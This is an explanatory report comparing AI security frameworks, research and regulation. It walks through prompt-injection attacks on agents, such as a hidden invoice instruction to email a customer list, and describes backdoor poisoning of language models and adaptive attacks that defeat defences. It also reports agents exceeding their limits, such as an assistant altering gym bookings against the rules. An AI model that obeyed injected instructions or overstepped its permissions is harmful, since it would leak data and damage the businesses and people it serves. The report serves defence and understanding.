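MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks on AI. It has four main parts: tactics (attackers' aims, such as stealing data), techniques (ways of achieving those aims), mitigations (defences) and case studies.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has grown quickly. Its July release has 16 tactics and 37 mitigations, up from 26 mitigations in an earlier version described in MITRE's *Updates* (2025). Counting sub-techniques, the number of techniques rose from 112 in that earlier version to about 170 by May 2026, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*.

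Much of the new material came from a project with 16 companies, including five banks, a hospital group, Microsoft and several security vendors. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) lists them all. Outsiders can also propose techniques, mitigations and case studies. MITRE now publishes updates every month.

Unlike OWASP, MITRE doesn't rank the techniques by importance. It labels each one by the strength of the evidence that it works:

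- **Feasible:** it has worked in research.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a test on a realistic system.
- **Realized:** a real attacker has used it in an incident.

These labels help a company with little money because it can start by defending against attacks already in use. But they shouldn't be its only guide, because an attack that researchers recently demonstrated could soon be used in a real incident, and it may do much more damage than an older one.

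Readers also need to check whether a case study describes an incident or an exercise. EC-Council, which trains security professionals, describes all 57 case studies as "real-world", but MITRE divides them into these two categories. Of the 17 with the lowest numbers, 12 are exercises and five are incidents. In one exercise, a team at Palo Alto Networks fooled a copy of the company's own malware detector. One of the incidents was a fraud in which two people in China tricked a tax office's facial recognition system and collected $77 million.

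MITRE can also combine techniques to show how an entire attack works. After studying attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous supervision, MITRE (2026) identified "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. For example, if five different attacks all depend on the agent running a command it read on a web page, a company can stop all five by blocking that step, which takes much less work than defending against each attack separately.

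### Control catalogues

The Cloud Security Alliance designed its AI Controls Matrix for audits. Version 1.1, from June 2026, has 247 controls, four more than the original 2025 version, in 18 domains. The package also includes instructions for auditors, a 320-question questionnaire, and separate guidelines for five roles, such as model providers, application providers and customers (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*).

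The Cloud Security Alliance developed the matrix by consensus among AI and security professionals, according to its *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix*. It started from its existing catalogue for cloud computing and kept everything in it, which is why the matrix covers matters such as physical security and staff departures, which neither OWASP's lists nor ATLAS deals with in much detail.

A company can answer the questionnaire itself and submit the answers to the Alliance's registry, or seek certification from an outside auditor. The UK code has no such certification. A self-assessment is useful mainly because customers can read the answers and ask about them, but it isn't independent evidence that any control is in place.

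The Alliance also compared the matrix with five other frameworks:

| Framework | Controls fully matched | Partly matched | Not matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC4, from Germany's cyber agency | 210 | 34 | 3 |
| ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI | 145 | 97 | 5 |
| AIUC-1, on AI agents | 70 | 73 | 104 |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 |
| NIST's AI risk framework and its generative AI profile | 18 | 119 | 110 |

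These figures show how much of the matrix appears in each framework. A company preparing for the AI Act needs to know how much of the Act the matrix covers, because it could have all 247 controls in place and still miss a duty that doesn't correspond to any of them.

### One control in three documents

We can compare the three kinds of document using a hypothetical furniture wholesaler. Its agent reads suppliers' invoices, checks them against the order database, pays them, and emails suppliers about mistakes. An attacker sends an invoice containing a hidden instruction to email the customer list to an outside address. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* uses a similar attack to illustrate tool misuse.

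The engineer starts with OWASP. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* traces the problem to three causes: too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. She finds all of them in her system:

- **Functionality:** the email tool can also delete messages and change forwarding rules, which the agent never needs to do. She removes both functions.
- **Permissions:** the agent only has to read orders, but its database account can also change and delete them. She gives it a read-only account that can't open the customer list. OWASP has almost the same example.
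- **Autonomy:** the agent makes payments without asking anyone. She adds a confirmation step.

OWASP calls the general idea "least agency" in its list for agents. Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* explains that agents should get only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. This goes further than the older principle of least privilege. An agent might need permission to make payments but not the freedom to decide on its own when to make them.

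The customer list is now safe, but the attack remains possible. The agent still has to read invoices, look up orders and send emails, so a hidden instruction could make it send one supplier's prices to a competitor.

ATLAS deals with this remaining problem better because MITRE starts from what the attacker does. The relevant technique is "AI Agent Tools", which MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Tools* defines as attackers prompting a system to use the tools its agent can access. PromptRiskDB's *AI Agent Tools*, a copy of the ATLAS entry, lists the technique's maturity as "demonstrated" and links it to five mitigations, including tool permissions and logging.

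The most useful mitigation for the wholesaler is AML.M0030, which restricts the agent's tools once untrusted data has entered the model's context. The engineer could let the agent send emails freely until it opens an invoice, then require staff to approve any later email. This applies the same idea as the taint tracing in Singapore's guide, but the software enforces it as a rule while the agent is working.

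MITRE also distinguishes agents that serve many people from agents that represent one person. An agent that represents one person should never have permissions that person lacks. This rule would have prevented the leak in Wong's example, where an intern's assistant could read the chief financial officer's files. The wholesaler's agent serves the whole accounts department, so no single person's permissions can set the limit, and the engineer has to define a role for the agent itself.

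MITRE acknowledges that approvals take time and suggests matching the amount of human oversight to the consequences of the action. If the agent sends 60 emails a day and a clerk needs 30 seconds to check each one, approving them all takes half an hour a day. That is probably worthwhile for emails that contain prices. For a standard message confirming that an invoice has arrived, a fixed template would take less time and be at least as safe.

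The engineer has fixed the system, but she can't be sure it will stay fixed. In March, a colleague gives the agent access to payroll records for a one-week project and forgets to revoke it.

The AI Controls Matrix is the most helpful document here. Its control IAM-18 restricts agents to the tools they need for the task at hand. The first step in Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) is to list the agent's tools, sort them by risk and sensitivity, and give each one an owner. Other controls in the same domain include a review of access rights at least once a year and, where possible, temporary permissions that expire automatically. An expiring permission would have ended the payroll access after a week. Without one, the yearly review should find the access, but by then the agent might have had it for months.

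An auditor can check all of this without understanding much about language models. She can ask for the inventory, compare a few tools' settings with the list, and look at the date of the last review. OWASP's list and ATLAS don't give her anything as specific to ask for.

But the wholesaler could have passed this audit before the engineer read ATLAS. The agent needs to read invoices and send email, so both tools belong in the inventory, and the danger comes from using them together. A good auditor might find the problem through the matrix's separate controls on prompt injection and on security boundaries for agents, but one who checked only IAM-18 would probably miss it.

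If the wholesaler can use only one of these documents, it should probably start with OWASP's list, because it is short and its fixes are mostly cheap. A company whose agent regularly reads text from strangers should then look at ATLAS. The matrix makes most sense for a company that needs to convince customers or regulators, or that has too many agents to keep track of what each is allowed to do.

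Some companies publish their own frameworks. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, grades how securely an organisation lets agents use tools. At level 1, the agents have blanket access and decide for themselves what they are authorised to do. At level 2, each agent has its own identity and permissions limited to the tools it needs. A scale like this helps a manager see what to improve next, which is hard to work out from a list of 247 controls.

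### Protecting model weights

The wholesaler rents its model and never sees the weights. For a company that develops a leading model, the weights may be the most valuable thing it owns, and a thief who copies them can remove the safeguards and run the model anywhere. The American research institute RAND addressed this problem in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues. They identified 38 ways to attack a developer and defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that each could probably stop:

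| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state hacking organisations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
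| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of them | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

This approach is useful because it makes a developer say whom it is trying to keep out. A developer that aims for SL3 expects to stop a criminal gang but not a determined intelligence agency. That is more specific than "we protect our weights", so an outsider can argue about whether it is good enough for a particular model.

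RAND's recommendations include keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and planning for dishonest employees. Developers can also limit how fast data leaves the systems that hold the weights. A thief could copy one terabyte of weights in under three hours at 100 megabytes a second, but would need more than 11 days at one megabyte a second, giving the security team a much better chance of noticing.

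Developers have stated their security targets in different ways. When Anthropic introduced stronger protections in May 2025, it said they were meant to stop attackers such as criminal groups, but not sophisticated state attackers. Google DeepMind's framework of the same year linked RAND's security levels to what a model can do, for example recommending roughly SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also has developers specify which attackers they intend to stop.

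However, setting SL4 as a target doesn't show that a developer has reached it. The only convincing test would be an attack by people as skilled as a state agency's hackers, which few developers can arrange. A developer that has never detected a theft may have excellent security, or it may have missed a theft that happened.

### From industry to government and back

Industry material enters government guidance partly through citations. ETSI cites OWASP, MITRE, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and OpenAI in the European standard, and Singapore's cyber agency draws on threats identified by OWASP in its addendum on agents. People can also carry ideas from industry to government. Sotiropoulos, for example, worked on both OWASP's list and the guide to the UK code.

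The influence runs in both directions. The Cloud Security Alliance refers readers to NIST's catalogue for sandboxing and to OWASP's list for checking inputs. OWASP maps its risks to NIST and to ATLAS. In July 2026, MITRE added a mitigation on limiting how much computing power a request can use, citing only OWASP's entry on unbounded consumption.

This makes the documents easier to use together, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence than it looks. If four documents recommend a control and three of the recommendations were copied from the fourth, the reader has only one independent opinion.

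Citations can also go out of date. RAND's *Access Controls*, a page of practical advice, links its subject to "LLM10: Model Theft", the tenth risk in OWASP's first list for language models. In the 2026 list, the tenth risk is improper output handling. Anyone who cites one of these risks should give the year as well as the number.

### Who benefits from the advice?

Many people who write industry guidance work for companies that sell security products. They have a reason to emphasise the dangers their products address, even if they are sincere.

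Connections between the guidance and security vendors are easy to find. OWASP announced its 2026 list and its new sponsors in the same press release. In that release, Bargury, whose company Zenity sells security for AI agents, said that the high ranking of excessive agency "tells enterprises where to start". Zenity had also helped MITRE write its first techniques for agents. Palo Alto Networks advertises products for all ten of OWASP's agent risks. MITRE's ATLAS entry on protecting an agent's memory names a Microsoft toolkit, and Microsoft was one of the 16 companies in the project that expanded ATLAS.

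Even a research institute can rely on vendors. RAND's page on access controls takes its three main types from Permit, a company whose product the page later lists among its recommended solutions.

None of this proves the advice is wrong. Security companies and large users of AI often see new attacks first, because the attacks happen to them or their customers. Cunningham and Dotter make this argument about MITRE's partners, who they say have "a direct view of both the opportunity and the emerging risk". The five banks in that project mostly buy security products, so they have good reason to object to advice that would waste their money. Drafts and knowledge bases are also open to comment, and OWASP's use of incident data makes it harder to promote a danger that rarely occurs.

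Inviting comments on drafts and using incident data are helpful but incomplete safeguards against vendor bias. A security vendor can pay an employee to comment, while a furniture wholesaler's only engineer may not have time. Incident data has a similar bias if vendors supply many of the reports, since they are most likely to find the attacks they already look for.

The wholesaler's case suggests that the problem is smaller for some controls than for others. The engineer removed two functions, changed a database account and added approval steps without buying anything, so a vendor would gain little by exaggerating the need for those changes. Advice to monitor agents for unusual behaviour deserves more suspicion, because a small company would probably have to buy a product to follow it. Before buying one, the company should ask whether removing a tool or a permission would deal with the same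 risk.

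## Do the recommended controls work?

"A control works" can mean that it stops attacks in tests, that organisations use it, or that organisations using it suffer fewer incidents. Researchers have thoroughly tested defences against data poisoning and prompt injection since 2025, and official surveys give some idea of adoption. Neither the tests nor the surveys measure the effect on incidents, which is much harder to determine.

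### How many documents does it take to poison a model?

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of a model's training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), that would be about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Large models might therefore seem hard to poison with only a few bad documents among millions of good ones.

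Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker may need far fewer poisoned documents. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Most of the larger models received proportionally more data. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain phrase. In this case, the phrase made the model produce gibberish.

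The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The researchers saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

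A dataset can therefore be dangerous even when almost all of it is clean. Random sampling works well for checking whether records are complete, but it is nearly useless for finding poisoned ones. If 250 documents out of 155 million are poisoned, a random sample of 10,000 has a 1.6% chance of including any of them.

Developers would have to screen every document automatically. If an attacker can't predict which documents will get through, a filter that removes 90% of them raises the number the attacker must plant from 250 to about 2,500, and a filter that removes 99% raises it to 25,000. This makes the attack harder, but a bigger dataset gives the developer no extra protection.

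Testing the finished model isn't a reliable substitute, because the model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger phrase, which the testers don't know. The records of public training data that ETSI requires could help a developer find the altered pages and, from them, the phrase.

The study does not show that 250 documents would compromise a commercial chatbot. Producing gibberish is simple, and a more complicated behaviour might take more poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, extra training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages. The results are strong evidence against judging a dataset by the percentage of it that is poisoned, but they tell us less about how often a real attack would succeed.

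### What happens when attackers adapt?

Researchers who propose a defence against prompt injection have often tested it on a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get around a model's safeguards), using attackers who adapted to each defence. The original tests of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero, but attackers who adapted succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against two defences that change how the prompt presents the user's request, the attack success rate rose from as little as 1% to over 95%.

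Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and knowledge of the defences. This is the right way to test whether a defence can be broken, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary criminals would make that much effort. A gateway that stops 95% of malicious prompts copied from the internet might stop very few from someone who can keep testing new ones against it.

A public competition better shows what skilled people can achieve without special access. Its 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and 8,648 of them (about 3%) succeeded, according to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). Some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants also had to hide the attack from the user, so a victim who read only the agent's final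 reply wouldn't have noticed anything wrong.

Even a 0.5% success rate can leave a substantial risk, because attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

Models have become much more resistant since then. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026, attacks from that competition worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. To test whether the problem was solved, the Google DeepMind team built a stronger automated attacker. They gave it up to 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios, in which it had to make the model use a tool unrelated to the user's request.

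| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted for 150 tries | Scenarios resisted for all 320 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

The attacker in these tests was itself based on Gemini 4 Argon. When three weaker Gemini models were the attackers instead, Gemini 4 Argon resisted all 100 scenarios for 150 tries. A model that looks secure today may therefore look much less secure once attackers have a stronger model.

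The figures probably overstate the danger to someone using Gemini in a finished product. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google runs outside the model. They also chose harmless goals for the attacker, such as recording someone's blood pressure, so the model couldn't block an attack by detecting a dangerous action. In a separate comparison with the outside defences on, their attack succeeded in only six of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash. But that comparison used different scenarios, a weaker attacker and 25 tries instead of 320, so we can't tell how much the outside defences helped.

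### Filters compared with limits

A filter has to recognise an attack in order to stop it. A different approach is to limit what an agent can do regardless of what it reads. Google DeepMind's CaMeL is a prominent example. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how it divides the work:

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request, but no outside documents, and writes a plan.
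2. A "quarantined" model reads the outside documents and extracts the information that the plan needs. It has no access to tools.
3. Ordinary software carries out the plan. It keeps track of where each piece of data came from and checks the security rules before using any tool.

This is similar to taint tracing, but the software does it automatically on every task. Suppose a clerk at the furniture wholesaler asks the agent to pay an invoice. The privileged model writes the plan before any model reads the invoice, so an instruction hidden in the invoice to email the customer list can't add a step to the plan. The invoice could still contain a fraudster's bank details, so the wholesaler would also need a rule that the agent can only pay accounts already on file.

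Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, compared ten defences on agents that do tasks in banking, workplace chat and travel. Their automated attacker could see only whether an attack had succeeded, and had six rounds to improve it. The table shows some of the results for an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model:

| Defence | Type | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when not under attack |
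|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 59% | 52% | 67% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 13% | 33% | 65% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 28% | 44% |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 7% | 15% | 47% |
| Progent | Limits | 8% | 8% | 63% |
| DRIFT | Limits | 3% | 6% | 49% |
| ROPE | Limits | 6% | 4% | 60% |
| CaMeL | Limits | 0% | 0% | 26% |

PIGuard stopped all the fixed attacks, but more than a quarter of the adaptive ones got through. It also removed so much harmless text that the agent completed a third fewer tasks. CaMeL was the most secure of these defences but the least useful. Across the five models Ma and colleagues tested, attacks on agents protected by CaMeL succeeded at most 1.8% of the time, but the agents completed 26% to 53% of their tasks, compared with 63% to 90% without a defence.

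Progent and ROPE offered the best compromise in this test. Several of the researchers who ran it also developed ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

Whether CaMeL is worth its cost depends on how much damage an attack would do. Suppose a failed task costs a company $5 in staff time, and one task in 1,000 involves an attack. For every 1,000 tasks, an agent with CaMeL would fail on 369 more than one with Progent, at a cost of $1,845, and would prevent an average of 0.077 more successful attacks. CaMeL would therefore be the better choice only if a successful attack cost more than about $24,000. An attack could easily cost that much if the agent makes payments for a bank, but not if it books meeting rooms.

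Users can also reduce the risk by giving more precise instructions. When they told the GPT-4o-mini agent exactly what to do, adaptive attacks got past PIGuard 17% of the time. When they told it to follow whatever instructions it found in a document, such as a to-do list, the rate was 54%, though this is based on only 24 cases. Attacks got past Progent about 10% of the time or less, however precise the request was.

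There is also evidence against limits. On a second set of tasks, covering coding, shopping and everyday errands, the GPT-4o-mini agent completed 47% without a defence and 7% with Progent. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, tested Progent and a control modelled on CaMeL with five language models. Neither clearly reduced successful attacks, and Progent cut the agents' usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models for which the paper measured it. A model trained to resist injection did better.

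*INFUSE* adapted both controls to agents that work through a command line, and it limits its conclusion to those adaptations. The command line may be the problem, because a single tool that can run almost any command is much harder to restrict than one that only sends emails. The rules have to distinguish safe commands from dangerous ones.

Researchers also disagree about how much CaMeL reduces usefulness. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the reduction "comparatively modest" and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Ma and colleagues' results only partly fit this prediction. With CaMeL, the share of tasks completed fell by 40 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and by 25 for the newer GPT-5.4-mini. But it fell by 51 points for DeepSeek-v4-Flash, which had completed the most tasks without a defence. A company considering CaMeL should first test it on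 its own tasks.

### The Five Eyes guidance on agents

Six cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, the countries of the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance, published joint advice on AI agents on 1 May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) sorts the risks into five categories:

| Risk | What goes wrong | Example from the agencies |
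|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has too much access, or an attacker takes over its identity | An attacker compromises a minor tool and gains a purchasing agent's power to approve payments |
| Design and configuration | The organisation sets the system up insecurely | A support agent keeps relying on permissions that the system checked only at start-up |
| Behaviour | An agent acts in a way that nobody intended | An agent told to keep a system running turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
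| Structural | Faults spread between connected agents and tools | One agent invents information and other agents accept it as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out what caused an action | Several agents handle a payment, and the logs don't show which one made the mistake |

The agencies recommend more than 100 practices, grouped by stage:

- **Design:** give each agent its own identity, build in points where people can intervene, and use several layers of security.
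- **Development:** test agents in closed environments, allow only approved tools, and make it possible to return to an earlier version.
- **Deployment:** start with little access and autonomy and increase them gradually, isolate risky agents, and make agents stop and ask when they are uncertain.
- **Operation:** monitor what agents do internally as well as their outputs, issue temporary credentials for important actions, and require human approval for actions that could do serious harm.

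The agencies don't rank these practices, which makes the list hard for a small organisation to use. Their most important advice is to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Until standards and testing methods mature, organisations should prioritise containing and reversing damage over efficiency. The agencies also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since the organisation might instead simplify or stop the task.

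Tests of prompt injection support this caution for agents that read text from strangers and can take actions that are hard to undo. In the Google DeepMind test, even the most resistant model eventually failed in a third of the scenarios. The results for PIGuard and the other filters also fit the agencies' view that input filters only "partially mitigate" the risks. The tests provide much less evidence about an agent that reads only a company's own records, because an outsider would first have to get an instruction into those records.

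An agent can also do harm without an attacker. In August 2026, an AI assistant in Australia changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the change. When an organisation assesses an agent's risk, it therefore needs to consider everything the agent can change, even if the task seems as low-risk as booking a gym class.

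The agencies don't define "low-risk", but they recommend classifying an agent's actions by their likelihood, their potential impact and how easily someone could reverse them. By that standard, looking up an order is low-risk and paying a new supplier is not.

The more strictly an organisation interprets the caution, the less time it saves by using an agent. Suppose the furniture wholesaler receives 100 invoices a day and a clerk spends six minutes on each, or ten hours in total. If the agent prepares the payments and a clerk spends one minute approving each, the work takes the clerk an hour and 40 minutes. That saves 83% of the time the wholesaler would save by letting the agent pay on its own. If the wholesaler decides that agents shouldn't handle invoices at all, it saves no time.

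The more permissive interpretation seems reasonable, because the agencies describe how to approve high-stakes actions. But a clerk who has approved thousands of correct invoices may stop reading them carefully, so the wholesaler would still benefit from a rule that restricts payments to known accounts.

Limiting an agent's autonomy is riskier when it needs to act quickly. Australia's agency later advised organisations using agents for cyber defence to increase autonomy only as confidence and assurance improve, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*. That is sensible for an agent that could shut down a hospital's network by mistake. But an agent that has to wait for approval may act too late if an intruder is copying files overnight. One compromise would be to let the agent isolate a single laptop immediately, since staff can easily reverse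 that, and require approval for anything larger.

### How many organisations use the controls?

The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, included questions about AI security for the first time. The survey covered 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025. Of the businesses, 31% were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Within that group, 24% had security practices for AI, 38% planned to introduce them within a year, and 31% had no plans to. The figures for charities were similar.

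The 24% figure may understate adoption among companies that already use AI, because the group includes companies that were only considering it. It may also make companies look better protected than they are, since "security practices" could range from a full set of controls to a rule against pasting customers' names into a chatbot.

In the UK government's 2024 survey, 47% of organisations had no such practices. That figure excludes organisations that were only considering AI, so the two surveys don't show whether adoption is rising or falling.

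Many businesses also lack the ordinary controls that AI security depends on:

| Control | Share of UK businesses |
|---|---|
| Up-to-date malware protection | 81% |
| Restricted administrator rights | 73% |
| Two-factor authentication | 47% |
| Monitoring of users' activity | 30% |
| Review of risks from immediate suppliers | 15% |

The last figure is especially worrying for AI, because most businesses get their models from somebody else. Among large businesses, 48% review the risks from their suppliers, compared with 12% in the smallest category. NIST's assumption that users of its AI overlays already have a security programme is therefore much more realistic for large companies.

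Adoption of security practices can also fall back after rising. According to the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025), the share of small businesses that had assessed their cyber risks rose from 41% to 48% in a year, but it was back at 41% in the next survey. Some of this may be chance, since each survey uses a different sample, but it is a reason not to assume that the 38% of businesses planning AI security practices will all introduce them.

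Few organisations seem to get security advice directly from the agencies that write it. In one survey, only 1% of businesses named the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as a source of information, while 27% named outside consultants and IT providers. The agencies' advice may still reach businesses through these consultants and providers, but the survey doesn't show how much does.

### Do organisations with controls suffer fewer incidents?

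None of these studies links AI-specific controls to fewer incidents. The tests count successful attacks on simulated tasks, and the UK figures on AI show how many organisations have security practices.

Simply comparing organisations that use a control with those that don't wouldn't show whether it works, as figures on ordinary cyber security illustrate. In the UK survey, 90% of large businesses used two-factor authentication, compared with 43% of the smallest, but 69% of large businesses reported a breach or attack in the past year, compared with 42% of the smallest. Large businesses have more staff who can receive a fraudulent email, are more attractive targets, and are probably better at noticing attacks, so their higher rate doesn't mean that two-factor authentication causes breaches. Some may also have introduced their controls because of an earlier breach, since 61% of businesses that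 had one took steps to prevent another.

Better detection is a particular problem because DSIT can count only incidents that organisations notice and are willing to report. Suppose a company has ten incidents a year and notices three. It then introduces controls that cut incidents to five, along with monitoring that catches four of them. Its incidents have halved, but its reported number has risen from three to four. The same could easily happen with AI systems, for which logging and monitoring are among the most common recommendations.

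Changes over time are slightly more informative. The share of information and communication businesses that suffered a cyber crime fell from 43% to 22% in a year, while the share reporting any breach or attack stayed roughly the same. DSIT suggests that the sector's defences against the most serious attacks could be improving. This is plausible, but criminals may also have chosen other targets, and the survey doesn't show which controls, if any, contributed to the fall.

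Experience with ordinary security controls is most useful when AI systems face the same attack. If two-factor authentication stops a thief from getting into an email account with a stolen password, it should also stop the thief from getting into an agent's control panel with one. Its success there doesn't show whether a filter will detect a hidden instruction, because an attacker who uses prompt injection doesn't need to log in.

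Better evidence would require a large trial. Suppose 4% of companies using AI have a serious AI-related incident each year, and a control halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 1,140 companies with the control and 1,140 without. The UK survey probably included only about 160 businesses with any security practices for AI. A software supplier with thousands of customers could run such a trial by introducing a new control to a randomly chosen half of them first, as long as it looked equally hard for incidents in both groups.

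## When does voluntary guidance become binding?

Only about a quarter of the UK businesses that use or are considering AI have security practices for it. The UK code is voluntary, so the others aren't breaking it, but they could be breaking a law, a contract or a duty of care whose meaning depends partly on documents like the code.

### Laws that refer to standards

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life cycle. The Act classes software that screens job applicants as high-risk, so the recruitment model in NIST's overlay would have to meet this requirement if an employer used it in the EU, but most predictive maintenance models would not.

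Article 15 names several attacks, including data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to fool the model and attacks on confidentiality. Providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to them "where appropriate". Breaking the Act's duties on high-risk systems can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower).

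A company can't tell from the word "appropriate" how many attacks its model has to resist. EU product law usually handles this through harmonised standards, which work as follows:

1. The law sets a general requirement.
2. The European Commission asks a European standards body to write a standard for it.
3. The standards body publishes the standard.
4. The Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.
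5. Authorities must then presume that a company following the standard complies with the parts of the law that the standard covers.

Suppose a recruitment firm's model gives top marks to a candidate who hid instructions in a CV, and an authority investigates. If the firm followed a harmonised standard that covers this attack, it is presumed to comply, and the authority has to find evidence that it didn't. Without such a standard, the firm itself has to show that its controls were appropriate. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so the firm can choose other controls, but many companies will probably follow the standard because it makes their legal position easier to defend.

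The Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the AI standards, and they missed their original deadline of April 2025. In October 2025 they adopted special measures to speed up the work, aiming to have the standards available by the end of 2026. Their draft on cybersecurity for high-risk AI is prEN 18282. Even a finished standard gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it.

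The Act originally applied the duties on high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. Because of the delay, the EU institutions agreed in 2026 to move that date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as toys.

### Why EN 304 223 has no such status

ETSI's European standard, EN 304 223, does not fill this gap, although it covers AI security and national standards bodies had to adopt it by 30 September 2026. The Estonian version took effect on 31 December 2025, and iTeh Standards' *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026) dates the Slovenian one to 6 January 2026.

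That deadline applied only to the standards bodies. It was meant to spare companies selling in both Estonia and Slovenia from dealing with two different standards. Companies in those countries are still free to ignore EN 304 223. Estonia's catalogue entry, EVS's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), lists "None" under related EU directives or regulations.

Cadzow's *Polish presidency AI workshop* also traces the standard's earlier version to the UK's consultation on a code of practice, whereas a harmonised standard for the AI Act would have to answer the Commission's request. ETSI lists the Act only among references that are "not required for conformance". The standard has no annex matching its provisions to the Act's articles, so an authority couldn't tell which legal duties a company had met by following it. Cadzow lists a separate ETSI report that compares the Act's standardisation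 needs with ETSI's planned work.

EN 304 223 can still help a company with Article 15. The recruitment firm could use its records of training data to show that it took data poisoning seriously, and its test results to show that it tested the system with hidden instructions before release. An authority might well find this evidence persuasive, but it wouldn't have to accept it.

### A voluntary code that helps to prove compliance

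Article 55 of the AI Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to give the model and its physical infrastructure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity protection. Until a harmonised standard is available, the Act lets them use a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, to show that they comply.

Signing is optional, but a developer that doesn't sign must still show that it meets the duty in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta declined. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

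Under the code's security commitments, each signatory first states which attackers it intends to keep out, much as RAND's security levels are defined by the attackers they should stop. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state and the signatory's own employees. The signatory then implements measures to keep them out. An appendix lists specific measures, such as keeping a register of every device that stores the model's weights, encrypting the weights and limiting who can access them.

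A signatory can replace a listed measure if its alternative achieves the same objective. Suppose a listed measure requires a developer to alert its security team whenever someone copies weights to an unapproved device. A developer whose weights are stored only in hardware that can't export them might argue that it has met the objective more effectively, because there is no copying to detect. The argument would fail if employees could export the weights by entering a password.

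This is a sensible way to write rules for a field that changes quickly. The developer can adopt a better control without waiting for a new edition of the code, but it can't drop a control just because it is inconvenient. The disadvantage is that the developer is the first to judge whether two measures are equivalent, and it knows much more about its own systems than the Commission does. A fixed list would be easier to enforce, but it would force some companies to buy protection they don't need.

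### Purchasing and contracts

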